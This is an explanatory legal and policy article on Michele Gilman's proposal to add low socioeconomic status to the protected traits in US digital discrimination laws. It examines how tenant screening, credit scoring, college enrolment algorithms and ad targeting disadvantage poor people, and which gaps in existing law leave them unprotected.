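# Michele Gilman's proposal to outlaw digital discrimination based on poverty

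## Gilman's proposal and the discrimination law behind it

Landlords, lenders, employers, colleges and public agencies in the United States rely heavily on automated decision systems, which are software that scores, ranks or selects people, or recommends decisions about them. American civil rights law forbids most of these organizations from rejecting people because of race, sex or disability, but it generally allows them to reject people for being poor. In *Expanding Civil Rights to Combat Digital Discrimination on the Basis of Poverty* (2022), an article in the SMU Law Review, Michele Gilman proposes banning discrimination based on poverty when decisions are made using data and algorithms.

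Gilman is a poverty lawyer and a professor at the University of Baltimore School of Law. Since 2004 she has directed a clinic there whose students represent low-income clients. She is also an affiliate of Data & Society, a research institute in New York.

Gilman argues that any new law against digital discrimination should protect people of low socioeconomic status (SES), just as it protects people on the basis of race, gender or disability. SES is a person's economic and social position, which researchers usually judge by income, wealth, education and occupation. She uses "digital discrimination" broadly to cover the unfair exclusion, targeting or surveillance of people through their data profiles and through automated decisions.

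Gilman's argument has three parts. In Part I she explains where algorithmic bias comes from and how it harms poor people, focusing on tenant screening, credit scoring, higher education and targeted advertising. In Part II she surveys American discrimination and privacy law and finds no protection against digital discrimination based on socioeconomic status. She attributes this partly to a myth of meritocracy, which leads people to greatly overestimate how easily Americans climb the social ladder. She also reviews the reform bills of the time, which she considers valuable, though they did not directly address practices that target or exclude the poor. In Part III she presents her proposal and the arguments for and against it.

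### How a discrimination claim works

A discrimination statute lists the traits it covers, which lawyers call protected characteristics. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, familial status and disability, as Gilman notes in *The Impact of Proptech and the Datafication of Real Estate* (2025), her later article on property technology. Unless another law forbids it, a landlord may still refuse an applicant for almost any other reason, such as owning a large dog or having little money in the bank.

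American law recognises two kinds of discrimination based on the traits on the list. The first, disparate treatment, is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A landlord who sets screening software to reject applicants born in Mexico commits disparate treatment, even though the software carries out the rejection.

Under disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory without intent if it looks neutral, harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. The Supreme Court read this rule into employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs at a time when 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. Nobody had shown that employees with diplomas did better work, and the Court struck the requirement down.

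Disparate impact is important today because of software. A scoring model has no motives to uncover, and it can sort people by race without recording anyone's race. It can do this through a proxy, a data point such as a postcode or credit score that stands in for race. *A Home for Digital Equity* (Humber, 2023) reports that disparate impact claims have dominated the legal challenges to "algorithmic redlining", the use of software that shuts minority applicants out of housing.

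An impact claim usually runs in three steps:

1. The claimant shows an unequal outcome: the practice hurts the protected group markedly more than it hurts others.
2. The defendant offers a business justification, which means showing that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. If the justification holds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would meet the same need with less harm.

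The wording and the defendant's burden vary by statute. Under employment law, the defendant must show that a requirement is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the Fair Housing Act, lenders may be able to defend their use of credit scores by establishing a "valid interest" in it, according to Public Justice, a legal advocacy organisation that has been exploring suits against such uses. None of the steps helps a claimant whose trait is not on the statute's list of protected traits.

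### What would change

Gilman wants legislators to add low SES to the list of protected traits in what she calls "digital discrimination laws", meaning statutes on digital civil rights, data privacy and algorithmic accountability. In a civil rights statute, this would presumably give rejected applicants grounds to sue. In a privacy statute, it might bar companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate against the poor. Accountability statutes typically make companies test their systems for bias, and the addition would presumably require them to test for class bias too. A landlord who turned a poor applicant away in person, without using software or a data profile, would seem to fall outside all three kinds of law.

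Three questions of scope matter a good deal for how the protection would operate.

The article's introduction and conclusion don't define low socioeconomic status (SES). Gilman uses "low-income people", "people experiencing poverty" and "low-SES people" interchangeably. That is adequate for describing a social problem, but a statute would need a more precise definition, because a test based on income alone would protect different people than one that also counted wealth, education and occupation. For example, a retired widow with a small pension and a paid-off house is poor by income but not by wealth.

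Gilman is clearer about public bodies. Throughout, she counts governments among the culprits, alongside lenders, landlords and advertisers, for benefit systems that cut people off without explanation and for predictive policing. But her proposal would add poverty to the characteristics listed in statutes that other people will draft, so it would bind only those the statutes cover. A privacy act that bound only companies would not apply to a state benefits agency, even if it listed poverty.

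Gilman does not state explicitly in her introduction or conclusion whether the protection would cover unintended effects. Most of her examples, though, are of harm that can occur without anyone intending it, such as credit scores that "embed financial hardship" and tenant scores built on characteristics "with no proven connection to renter reliability". A ban on deliberate discrimination alone would miss nearly all of that harm, so she probably means to include disparate impact, and the example below assumes she does.

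### An invented tenant score

In a made-up example, a company sells landlords a tenant score, and 1,000 people apply for apartments through it. The score rejects 40% of low-income applicants and 10% of everyone else. Two hundred of the applicants are Black, and half of them have low incomes, compared with a quarter of the other applicants. Within each income group, the score rejects Black and other applicants at the same rate.

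| Group | Applicants | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| All other incomes | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Black applicants | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All other applicants | 800 | 140 | 17.5% |

The first case is a law that does not list SES as a protected trait. Under it, one of the 120 rejected low-income applicants can prove that the score screens out low-income applicants at four times the usual rate. But no statute makes the comparison between poor and better-off applicants relevant, so her claim fails before anyone asks whether the score accurately predicts who pays the rent.

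If the rejected applicant is Black, she can try a race claim. The rejection rates to compare are then 25% and 17.5%, because each racial group includes both poor and better-off people. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a group's acceptance rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. The rule does not govern housing, but it gives a sense of scale. By income, the acceptance rates are 60% and 90%, a ratio of about 0.67, which would fail. By race, they are 75% and 82.5%, a ratio of 0.91, which would pass. If the applicant is white, she has no race claim of this kind.

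If low SES were added to the list, the figures of 40% and 10% would satisfy the first step, and the company would have to justify its score. If it had never checked the score against what tenants went on to do, it would have little to offer and would probably lose. Such a lack of checking is plausible, since Gilman reports that there is little empirical evidence behind any of the data that go into tenant screening algorithms.

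But suppose the company has good records showing that tenants with failing scores missed the rent three times as often as other tenants. That would be a serious justification, and it is easier to find one for a score that disadvantages poor people than for one that disadvantages a racial group, because people pay rent out of income. The applicant would then need to propose an alternative, such as a score that ignores eviction cases the tenant won and gives credit for years of rent paid on time. If the new score predicted missed rent equally well but rejected 60 low-income applicants (20%) instead of 120, she should win. If missed payments rose sharply under the new score, the landlord would most likely keep the original, and the 120 rejections would be legal.

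Legal protection lets people bring a discrimination claim, but the claim can still fail, as a case about race shows. Carmen Arroyo asked her landlord to add her disabled son Mikhail to her lease, and the landlord refused after a report from the screening company CoreLogic flagged a disqualifying criminal record. The flag was based on a dismissed shoplifting arrest, which the report did not disclose. Arroyo and a fair housing organisation sued, arguing that CoreLogic's use of criminal records discriminated against Black and Latino applicants. Although the Fair Housing Act has covered race since 1968, the court ruled after a trial that CoreLogic was not liable because, according to Gilman, its marketing materials and contract terms disclaimed liability. Making low SES a protected trait would not by itself remove such an obstacle.

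### Gilman's reasons

Economic opportunity is the first benefit Gilman claims and the most important to her case. Automated systems control access to housing, jobs, healthcare and education, so a low score denies a poor person the things that might make her less poor. Gilman's 2025 article describes how this happens in housing. An eviction filing goes into the screening report, which makes the next apartment harder to get, and the resulting instability can lead to another filing. A rule that forced companies to justify such scores could break this cycle at the point where the data harm the tenant. How often it would do so depends on how many scores companies could justify, which can't be determined from the principle alone.

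She also expects the change to advance racial justice. Black and Latino Americans are more likely to be poor, to rent and to face eviction, so a system that penalises poverty penalises them disproportionately. With the invented score, an SES claim might serve them better than a race claim because it would use the 40% and the 10% directly, without first diluting them. It would also serve poor white applicants on the same terms, which may be a political advantage.

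Gilman also supports protection because she thinks it would generate information that could improve anti-poverty policy. Companies that might have to defend their rejection rates by SES would need to know those rates, and regulators could ask for them. She would have to address a drawback, since measuring outcomes by class means recording people's class, and much of her complaint is about how much companies and governments already record about the poor.

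The claim that protection can enhance technological innovation is the least supported of the five. The search for less discriminatory alternatives could plausibly encourage innovation by rewarding a vendor who found a way to predict missed rent without rejecting so many reliable tenants. Whether the rewards would outweigh the cost of compliance is an empirical question.

Last, she presents the proposal as a support for structural reform, a "counterweight" to opaque digital exploitation and "one step in the right direction". This modest claim is probably her safest. A discrimination rule redistributes chances among applicants, and Gilman doesn't claim that it would add housing or raise wages.

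In 2022, Gilman saw the country "at the cusp of a wave of lawmaking" on privacy and algorithms. That timing matters to her proposal because adding poverty as a protected characteristic is easier in a draft bill than in an existing law.

### From privacy rights to discrimination law

Gilman came to the proposal through her work on privacy. In *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* (2017), Mary Madden, Gilman, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick reported on a large, nationally representative telephone survey that oversampled low-income adults. Some groups of poorer internet users relied more on their phones to get online and did less to protect their privacy, a combination that the team thought might expose them to more harm. The team then examined hiring, college admissions and policing, where organisations use big data to predict behaviour, and found that the law gave low-income people little protection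 against digital discrimination in any of the three. They assessed remedies including a comprehensive privacy law, better digital literacy, and rights to due process.

In a 2019 commentary, published in Route Fifty as *Why Data Privacy is a Matter of Economic Justice*, Gilman described the gap in terms she would later build on. She wrote that lawsuits had pushed Facebook to stop letting advertisers target people by race, gender, age and postcode, but that advertisers could still discriminate against people for being poor because poverty was "not a protected category". At that point, she still proposed a privacy law on the European model as the remedy.

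She worked the remedy out in *Five Privacy Principles (from the GDPR) the United States Should Adopt* (2020). The GDPR is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018. Gilman wanted the United States to borrow five things from it:

- a right to an explanation of automated decisions
- a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated profiling
- a right to be forgotten, which lets people have old data erased
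- public participation in data processing programmes
- strong enforcement

Gilman argued that data privacy is a matter of economic justice as well as civil rights. She did not think the regulation would solve every problem, and she chose it partly because it seemed realistic, since she doubted that Congress would ever protect consumers more strongly than Europe does.

Those rights belong to everyone, rich or poor, which limits what they can do about poverty. A rejected tenant can learn from an explanation that she was turned down because of her credit history, but the explanation does not make that reason unlawful. For that, a statute has to prohibit certain grounds for rejection, or certain patterns of rejection, as discrimination law does. Peterman had already argued for adding SES to the general discrimination statutes in *Socioeconomic Status Discrimination* (2018). In 2022, Gilman applied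 the idea to the data laws then being prepared.

In doing so she went further than her European model. According to *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025), EU law does not treat SES as a protected ground, although some member states do in their national law. In October 2026 two European scholars, Philipp Hacker and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, posted a paper on whether non-discrimination law should protect SES. Its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty* (2026), gives as examples automated pricing that charges poorer people more and fraud detection that concentrates on welfare claimants while richer people avoid tax.

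## How scoring and targeting systems disadvantage poor people

Gilman argues that data systems harm low-income people in all four areas her article covers, from tenant screening to targeted advertising. The systems both exclude them from opportunities, such as a flat, a loan or a college place, and target them for exploitation, with offers that leave them worse off, such as payday loans or courses at for-profit colleges.

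Much of the research on these systems compares racial groups, probably because existing law addresses race. These studies are somewhat relevant to poverty, since Black and Latino Americans are more likely to be poor, but they can't show how a system treats people because they are poor. Some deliberately exclude the effects of poverty. In her 2025 article, Gilman cites an investigation by the news site The Markup, which found that lenders denied Black mortgage applicants at an 80% higher rate than white applicants with similar finances. Comparing applicants with similar finances is the right way to isolate race, but it removes any difference that comes from being poor.

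### Tenant screening

A tenant screening company collects an applicant's credit history, past addresses, eviction cases, criminal records, job and income from courts, credit bureaus and data brokers. It sends the landlord the records, a score, a recommendation to accept or decline, or some mix of these, and the landlord makes the final decision. The applicant usually pays for the report, which Gilman says costs $20 to $40, so five rejected applications can cost $100 to $200.

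The housing magazine Shelterforce (2025) cites the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as saying that most American landlords screen tenants this way, and adds that the share could be as high as 90%. Precise figures are hard to find. In its *Tenant Background Checks Market Report*, the CFPB acknowledged that it could not be sure its own sample of the industry, which has a few large companies and hundreds of small ones, was representative.

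TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) examines how far landlords defer to screening software. The advocacy group and Wonyoung So, a researcher at MIT, surveyed about 400 landlords and 1,000 renters in California. Of the landlords, 38% received only a score or recommendation, without the records behind it. Asked what they did with the result, 37% said they followed it and 60% said they reviewed it themselves. Among landlords charging the lowest rents, 40% said they followed it. TechEquity treats this as a sign that automated screening affects vulnerable renters most, but a three-point gap in a sample of about 400 could easily be due to chance. The survey also found that landlords accepted Black and Latino renters less often than white renters, but TechEquity says this does not establish that the software was the cause.

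The study that comes closest to measuring poverty concerns housing vouchers, with which the government pays part of the rent for more than 2.5 million households. *Choice denied* (So, Gade and Hangen, 2025) compared the screening criteria that property managers publish on their websites with data from a national survey of household finances. Voucher holders generally met the requirements for income relative to rent, because the subsidy keeps their own share of the rent low. But the rules on credit scores, bankruptcy and debt might exclude about one in ten of them. This estimate is based on published rules, and landlords may be stricter or more lenient in practice. Ability to pay and credit history usually go together, but these tenants could be rejected for their credit history even though they could afford the rent and the government guaranteed part of it. A study of landlords summarised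 by the American Sociological Association goes further and calls credit scores "a crude proxy for poverty".

### How an eviction filing makes people poorer

Eviction records do a particular kind of damage because they can turn one bad month into years of bad housing. The loop runs as follows:

1. A tenant loses a job or faces a large bill and falls behind on the rent.
2. The landlord files an eviction case. The filing is a public court record from that day, and in most places it stays public even if the tenant wins.
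3. Screening companies copy the filing into their databases. Some keep it after a court has sealed the case.
4. The next landlord sees the filing, or a low score based on it, and refuses the tenant.
5. The tenant pays for more applications, moves in with relatives or takes a worse flat. The extra cost and disruption make it harder to keep up with the next rent, and a second filing becomes more likely.

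*The Scarlet E* (Benfer, 2026) describes how an eviction filing made it harder for a father, and later his son, to rent a home. Randy Dillard rented a flat in the Bronx with a voucher. The ceiling leaked and then collapsed, so the housing authority stopped paying the landlord, who filed for eviction instead of making repairs. The filing put Dillard on a "do not rent" list, and landlords routinely turned him away even though he still had a voucher. Years later his son, Randy Jr., applied for his own first flat and was repeatedly refused because screening software had matched him to his father's case by name.

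Checking a date of birth would have cleared the son. This kind of error seems to be common. The Urban Institute's *Opening the "Black Box" of Tenant Screening* (2025) examines how hard it is to match eviction and criminal records to the right person without a unique identifier. The father's record was accurate, so better matching would not have helped him. He needed a rule about what landlords may do with a true record, which is the kind of rule Gilman wants. Gold's *Asymmetrical Tenancies* (2025) points out that tenants can't find out nearly as much about landlords as landlords can about tenants, so the next person to rent that flat would probably not have learned about the ceiling.

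The evidence is stronger for some steps of the loop than for others. About 3.6 million people a year face eviction filings, according to Bay Area Equity Atlas' *Eviction Records and Tenant Screening Protections*. Experimental evidence supports the link between an eviction record and a landlord's refusal. In *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022), landlords reviewed simulated screening reports, and according to MIT's summary of the experiment, they treated an eviction filing as if it were a completed eviction. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, also reports that landlords regularly reject people with any eviction history, regardless of how the case ended.

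The last step, from refusal to deeper hardship, is harder to prove. Benfer cites research linking an eviction filing to a 19% increase in early mortality, and reports that people who face losing their homes are more than twice as likely to experience depression. But people facing eviction often already have other troubles, so the filing may not cause all of this harm. Benfer also reports that the earlier a court seals an eviction record, the more stable the tenant's housing becomes. This is stronger evidence, because hiding the record should make little difference if hardship alone explained what happens to these tenants.

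Most detailed figures on who faces eviction are broken down by race. In the places Princeton's Eviction Lab tracked in 2025, Black people made up 28% of renters, but 39% of eviction filings named a Black defendant. Benfer reports a wider gap, with Black Americans making up 18.6% of renters and more than half of filings. Neither set of figures shows how many of these tenants were poor, although nonpayment of rent is the main reason for eviction.

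### Credit scoring

The dominant American credit score, FICO, is calculated from payment history, outstanding debt, length of credit history, applications for new credit and the share of available credit in use. Income isn't a factor, but a person who misses a bill after losing a job gets a lower score, which makes loans more expensive and renting harder, leaving less money for the next bill. Gilman (2020) calls this a vicious cycle in *Poverty Lawgorithms*, a guide for poverty lawyers. The traditional score also counts mortgage payments but not rent paid on time, so paying for housing builds credit for homeowners but not for tenants.

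Other people have no credit score, either because the credit bureaus have no record of them, which makes them "credit invisible", or because their record is too thin or too old to score. In *Credit Invisibles* (2015), Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara of the CFPB estimated the size of both groups as of 2010 and found large differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods. The CFPB corrected the national figures in Kambara and Luce's *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (2025).

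| Share of adults | No credit record | Record but no score | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income neighbourhoods, 2010 (uncorrected) | almost 30% | 15% | about 55% |
| Upper-income neighbourhoods, 2010 (uncorrected) | 4% | 5% | about 91% |
| All adults, 2010 (original) | 11.0% | 8.3% | 80.7% |
| All adults, 2010 (corrected) | 5.8% | 12.7% | 81.6% |
| All adults, 2020 | 2.7% | 9.8% | 87.5% |

A CFPB (2016) brief classifies a neighbourhood as low-income if its median household income is less than half that of the surrounding area, and as upper-income if it is more than 120% of that area's median. The figures here use these definitions, so a poor household in a rich neighbourhood counts as upper-income.

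By the original estimates, about 45% of adults in low-income neighbourhoods had no usable credit score, compared with 9% in upper-income ones. Gilman's 2025 article overstates this fivefold gap by comparing the 45% with 4%. The 4% includes only adults in upper-income neighbourhoods who had no credit record, and omits the 5% who had a record but no score.

The original data left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the CFPB counted many of them as invisible even though they had a record. Correcting this roughly halved the number of invisible adults, from 25.9 million to 13.5 million, but barely changed the share of adults without a usable score, from 19.3% to 18.4%. The neighbourhood gap in usable scores may therefore be about right for 2010, but the split between "no record" and "no score" is not reliable. Kambara and Luce left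 recalculating the neighbourhood figures for later work. The national share without a score fell by about a third by 2020, so the 45% figure for poor neighbourhoods is probably out of date.

Having a credit record is not always better than having none. In 2017 the CFPB reported that people in lower-income areas are more likely to enter the credit system through a negative record, such as an unpaid debt. In higher-income areas 30% of people started their credit history with a co-borrower or as an authorised user of someone else's account, compared with 14.9% in lower-income areas. Teenagers can start adult life with a good score if their parents have a credit card and add them to it.

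### Lending based on wider data

More data might help some poor people with thin or damaged credit files qualify for loans. Lenders and scoring companies have experimented with using rent, utility bills and bank transactions, and some online lenders look at education, shopping and how fast an applicant scrolls through the loan terms.

Rent is the most promising of these. The Real Deal's *Tenant rent payment reporting on the rise* describes a 2025 Urban Institute study in which renters who opted into "positive-only" reporting, which sends credit bureaus only the payments tenants make and not the ones they miss, were 12% more likely to have a credit score of at least 601, the start of the "near-prime" range. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, cites the property site Zillow's claim that its own reporting service has helped more than 140,000 renters build stronger credit. Full reporting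 would be riskier for tenants with unstable incomes, because it would also include missed payments.

Gilman says the evidence on online lending as a whole is mixed. She cites a 2021 working paper by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael to show that lenders using alternative data can extend credit to people with low credit scores. But other studies found that online lenders favour creditworthy borrowers more than traditional lenders do, and a review of the research concluded that most of their borrowers could have borrowed elsewhere. Two more of her sources compare borrowers by race. One found that machine-learning models were more likely to benefit white and Asian American borrowers than Black and Latino ones. The other found that algorithmic lending can reduce discrimination in loan pricing compared with face-to-face lending, but doesn't eliminate it.

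Gilman had already warned in her 2020 guide that some alternative data would probably help low-income consumers and some would harm them. That seems right, so a law that only kept lenders from using more data would shut out some of the people it was meant to protect. A workable version of her proposed law would have to address whom a model approves and on what terms.

### Higher education

Gilman writes that algorithms in higher education "favor the wealthy and prey on the poor". Her claim about favoring the wealthy concerns ordinary colleges, starting with how they recruit. Washington Monthly's *The Student Recruitment Industrial Complex* (2024) reports that enrolment managers prize students they call "slugs", who have middling or low grades but have money, and will probably accept a place and pay a large share of the tuition. Mid-ranked universities without large endowments seek such students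 to balance their budgets.

Software then helps set the price. According to Brookings' *Enrollment Algorithms Are Contributing To The Crises Of Higher Education* (2021), hundreds of institutions buy systems that work in two stages. The first predicts how likely each prospective student is to enrol, and the second helps the college distribute scholarships so that more students enrol.

A college's aid system can disadvantage poor students without anyone intending it. A hypothetical college charges $40,000 a year and has $30,000 to give in discounts. Three well-off applicants would each enrol with a $10,000 discount, and together they would pay $90,000. One poor applicant would need the whole $30,000 and would pay $10,000. A system that maximises enrolment or revenue would give the money to the three well-off applicants. It could do so without data on family income, using only predictions of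 how each applicant would respond to an offer.

It is less clear how often this happens. Brookings says the prevailing evidence suggests that these algorithms generally reduce scholarship funding, but that finding is about students as a whole. Government Technology reports criticism that the systems "may be" filtering out poor applicants who need larger aid packages. A version of the Brookings analysis at Tech Policy Press says that an extra $1,000 in unsubsidised loans lowered low-income students' likelihood of graduating by over 5%. This is evidence against the algorithms only to the extent that students borrow to replace scholarships they would otherwise have had.

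Gilman also objects to targeting. For-profit colleges use data profiles to find low-income people and sell them courses, which students often pay for with expensive loans. Students whom scoring systems have priced out of ordinary colleges are obvious customers for these schools.

### Targeted advertising

An advertising profile draws on browsing, purchases, location, app use and social contacts. Data brokers and platforms use it to sort people into audiences, and advertisers choose which audience to target. The platform then decides who in that audience sees the advert, based partly on who seems likely to respond and what other advertisers are bidding. Either stage can cause a poor person to miss an advert for a good job or get a stream of adverts for bad loans.

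Payday loans show how expensive the bad offers can be. Online payday loans have an average annual rate of 650%, and 80% of payday loans go to cover earlier ones, according to Gilman's 2020 guide, which uses Pew Charitable Trusts research from 2014 and 2016. At that rate, borrowing $300 for two weeks costs about $75. A borrower who renews the loan three times has paid about $300 in charges and still owes the original $300.

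Lawyers have an older name for this pattern, "reverse redlining". After denying mortgages to Black neighbourhoods through redlining, lenders sold residents overpriced ones, even when they qualified for better terms. Sam Gilman (a different author from Michele Gilman) applies the term to online adverts for inferior housing, job services and credit in *Proliferating Predation* (2019), and proposes banning targeted advertising for such products.

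The experiments on advertising mostly measure differences by race and gender. Michele Gilman describes one in which researchers ran several housing adverts on Facebook with the same budget and target audience. Some adverts reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black, because Facebook's delivery system responded to their content. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extends this type of test to education adverts, again by race. The same mechanism could plausibly sort people by income, since income also affects what people click on, but this is an inference from the studies rather than one of their findings.

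Targeting is also harder for its victims to notice than rejection. A rejected tenant knows about the rejection, but someone who was never shown a job advert doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Someone who took out a payday loan after clicking on an advert got what it offered. To show that a lender targeted poor people, a claimant would need to know who else saw the advert and who didn't, and the platform holds that information.

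## What existing law covers and what it leaves out

Gilman writes that under American law "it is perfectly legal to discriminate against people because they are poor". This is true almost everywhere in the United States for discrimination based on low socioeconomic status itself. One exception is Puerto Rico, whose constitution forbids discrimination based on "social origin or condition". Elsewhere, the exceptions mostly concern where a person's money comes from, and they help some poor people much more than others.

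### The Constitution

The leading case is *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Texas paid for its schools partly through local property taxes. In the 1967–68 school year, the poor Edgewood district in San Antonio had $356 to spend on each pupil, while nearby Alamo Heights had $594, even though Edgewood taxed its property at a higher rate. Edgewood parents argued that this funding system violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

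The Supreme Court upheld Texas's school funding system by five votes to four. If the Court had treated wealth as it treats race, Texas would have needed a compelling reason for the differences in funding between districts. The majority declined to do so. It said the parents had not identified a definite class of poor people, since poor families don't all live in districts with little taxable property, and that no child had lost schooling altogether. It therefore applied rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, which a law passes if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. The majority found that the system passed because it preserved local control of schools.

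That reasoning left room for a later case about a better-defined group, but in *Harris v. McRae* (1980) the Court said that poverty alone does not trigger stricter review. Gilman attributes the lack of stricter review to a ruling that poverty is not "immutable", meaning that people can in principle escape it, but *Rodriguez* does not rest on that reason.

A state can therefore aim fraud-detection software at benefit claimants if doing so is plausibly linked to saving public money. Claimants have stronger constitutional protection on procedure. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. In 2016, a federal court in Idaho found that the state's formula for setting disabled people's Medicaid budgets violated due process. Some of the unexplained benefit cuts that Gilman describes may already be unconstitutional.

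Legislatures can still protect poor people, because the Constitution sets only a minimum. Its equal protection guarantee binds governments, not private landlords or lenders. Courts apply only rational-basis review to age and disability, as they do to poverty, yet Congress has banned employers from discriminating on either ground. *Socioeconomic Status Discrimination* proposes similar statutory protection for socioeconomic status because courts have refused to protect it under the Constitution.

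A federal ban on SES discrimination probably would not let people sue states for damages, partly because SES has weak constitutional status. In 2000 and 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that state employees could not sue their states for damages under the federal bans on age and disability discrimination at work, partly because those traits get only rational-basis review. This limit matters because some of Gilman's complaints are about state agencies.

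### What the federal statutes list

| Area | Main statutes | Protected traits |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, familial status, disability |
| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and separate acts on age, disability and genetic information | Race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age from 40, disability, genetic information |
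| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, past use of consumer credit rights |

Only the credit statute mentions income. PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases* lists public-assistance income among the statute's protected characteristics, alongside race and sex. Congress added this partial protection in 1976, almost fifty years before Gilman's proposal.

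The protection covers the source of an applicant's income, but lenders can still consider the amount. Suppose one applicant receives $1,500 a month in disability benefits and another earns $1,500 a month as a cleaner. A lender can't reject the first applicant for receiving government money. It can ask how long the benefits are likely to last, as it might ask about a temporary job. It can also reject both applicants if $1,500 a month is too little to repay the loan.

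### Source-of-income protection

About twenty states, and many cities and counties, apply a similar idea to housing through source-of-income laws, which bar landlords from rejecting people because their money comes from benefits, a housing voucher or another lawful source. Tenants often use these laws. Source of income was the most common category among complaints based on traits that only state or local law protects, according to JD Supra's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report*.

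Coverage varies by place. Texas bars its cities from requiring most landlords to accept housing vouchers. Wisconsin bars landlords from discriminating based on a tenant's lawful source of income, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that a voucher did not count as income under the state's law. California goes further than most states by requiring landlords who set a minimum income for a tenant with a rent subsidy to base it on the tenant's own share of the rent.

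This rule can determine whether an applicant is able to use a voucher. If a flat costs $2,000 a month and the landlord requires three times the rent in income, an applicant needs $6,000 a month. Few people poor enough to get a voucher earn that. But if the voucher pays $1,500 and the multiple applies only to the tenant's $500 share, the applicant needs just $1,500. Since 2024 California has also required landlords who check a subsidised applicant's credit history to let the applicant offer other evidence of ability to pay, such as bank statements.

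Source-of-income protection doesn't help the cleaner without a voucher. A landlord can apply the $6,000 requirement to her, and she has no source-of-income complaint because the landlord accepts wages. Most low-income renters receive no federal rental assistance, so this protection leaves out most of the people Gilman wants to cover.

### The SafeRent case

*Louis v. SafeRent* shows how much these categories matter. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts. The management company rejected her because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant screening company. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company said it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

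Her lawsuit alleged that the score did not account for the value of vouchers and gave too much weight to credit information (Fortune, 2024). Both choices are questionable for voucher holders, since the government pays much of their rent.

The plaintiffs' main discrimination claims were that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, which federal and Massachusetts law both address, and that it discriminated against voucher holders, whom Massachusetts law protects. SafeRent replied that landlords, not SafeRent, made the housing decisions, but in July 2023 the judge allowed the discrimination claims to proceed.

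SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop showing scores for voucher holders in certain cases, and to have an outside organisation validate any new score it developed for them. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory, and the terms do not bind other screening companies.

A white applicant with low wages, the same credit history and no voucher would have had neither claim. Her credit history would also have understated her reliability as a tenant, but no discrimination statute would have covered that complaint. She might have had a different claim if the score disadvantaged people with disabilities or families with children. If poverty was her only disadvantage, the score would have been lawful even if it predicted her rent payments badly.

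The plaintiffs in the CoreLogic case appealed after losing their race claim in July 2023. The judge did find that CoreLogic had broken credit-reporting law by failing to give Carmen Arroyo her son's file.

### Accurate records of poverty

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs credit bureaus and tenant screening companies. It gives people several rights that don't depend on a protected trait:

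- The company must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.
- A landlord or lender who rejects someone because of a report must say so and name the company that supplied it.
- The person can see the file and dispute errors, which the company must then investigate.
- Most negative information must leave the report after seven years, although bankruptcies can stay for ten.

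These rights are weaker in practice. Many landlords don't properly tell applicants that they can dispute a report, according to Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*, so the same error can lead to another rejection. In its *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, Upturn argues that companies' methods of matching court records to people fall short of the accuracy standard, and asks the CFPB to say so.

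Better enforcement of existing law would not have helped Randy Dillard, because his eviction filing was real. A screening company can generally report a real filing for seven years, and a landlord can reject him for it at any point in that time. The same goes for a missed medical bill or a low bank balance.

Some states restrict the use of accurate information. Several seal certain eviction records, and Illinois has barred most employers from using credit history in hiring since 2011. These rules protect poor people without defining poverty, which makes them easier to draft than a ban on discrimination based on socioeconomic status. But each covers only one kind of record, and a company can often use another that contains similar information.

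General privacy laws do little to fill the gap. California's law lets people see and delete much of the data companies hold about them, but it largely exempts data regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Virginia's law forbids companies to process personal data in ways that violate existing discrimination laws, so it has the same gaps as those laws, including the lack of protection for socioeconomic status.

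### What the bills and AI laws name

The texts of the bills from around 2022 mostly support Gilman's view that the bills did not directly address harm to the poor, though two came closer to doing so than her view suggests.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, introduced in June 2022, would have banned companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or disability, but not by income. The bill did include "income level" in its definition of sensitive data, which companies could have collected only when strictly necessary. It would therefore have restricted a lender's collection of income data, but would not have stopped the lender from rejecting someone for being poor. The bill also exempted government bodies.

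The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required companies to test whether automated systems used for important decisions performed differently for different groups, including groups defined by socioeconomic status. This matches one part of Gilman's proposal, the collection of evidence about class bias. But the bill would not have made such bias unlawful discrimination.

In the District of Columbia, the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, first introduced in 2021, would have banned discriminatory automated decisions about credit, housing, jobs and other opportunities. Its protected traits included source of income but not income level, so it would have given Mary Louis a claim but not the cleaner.

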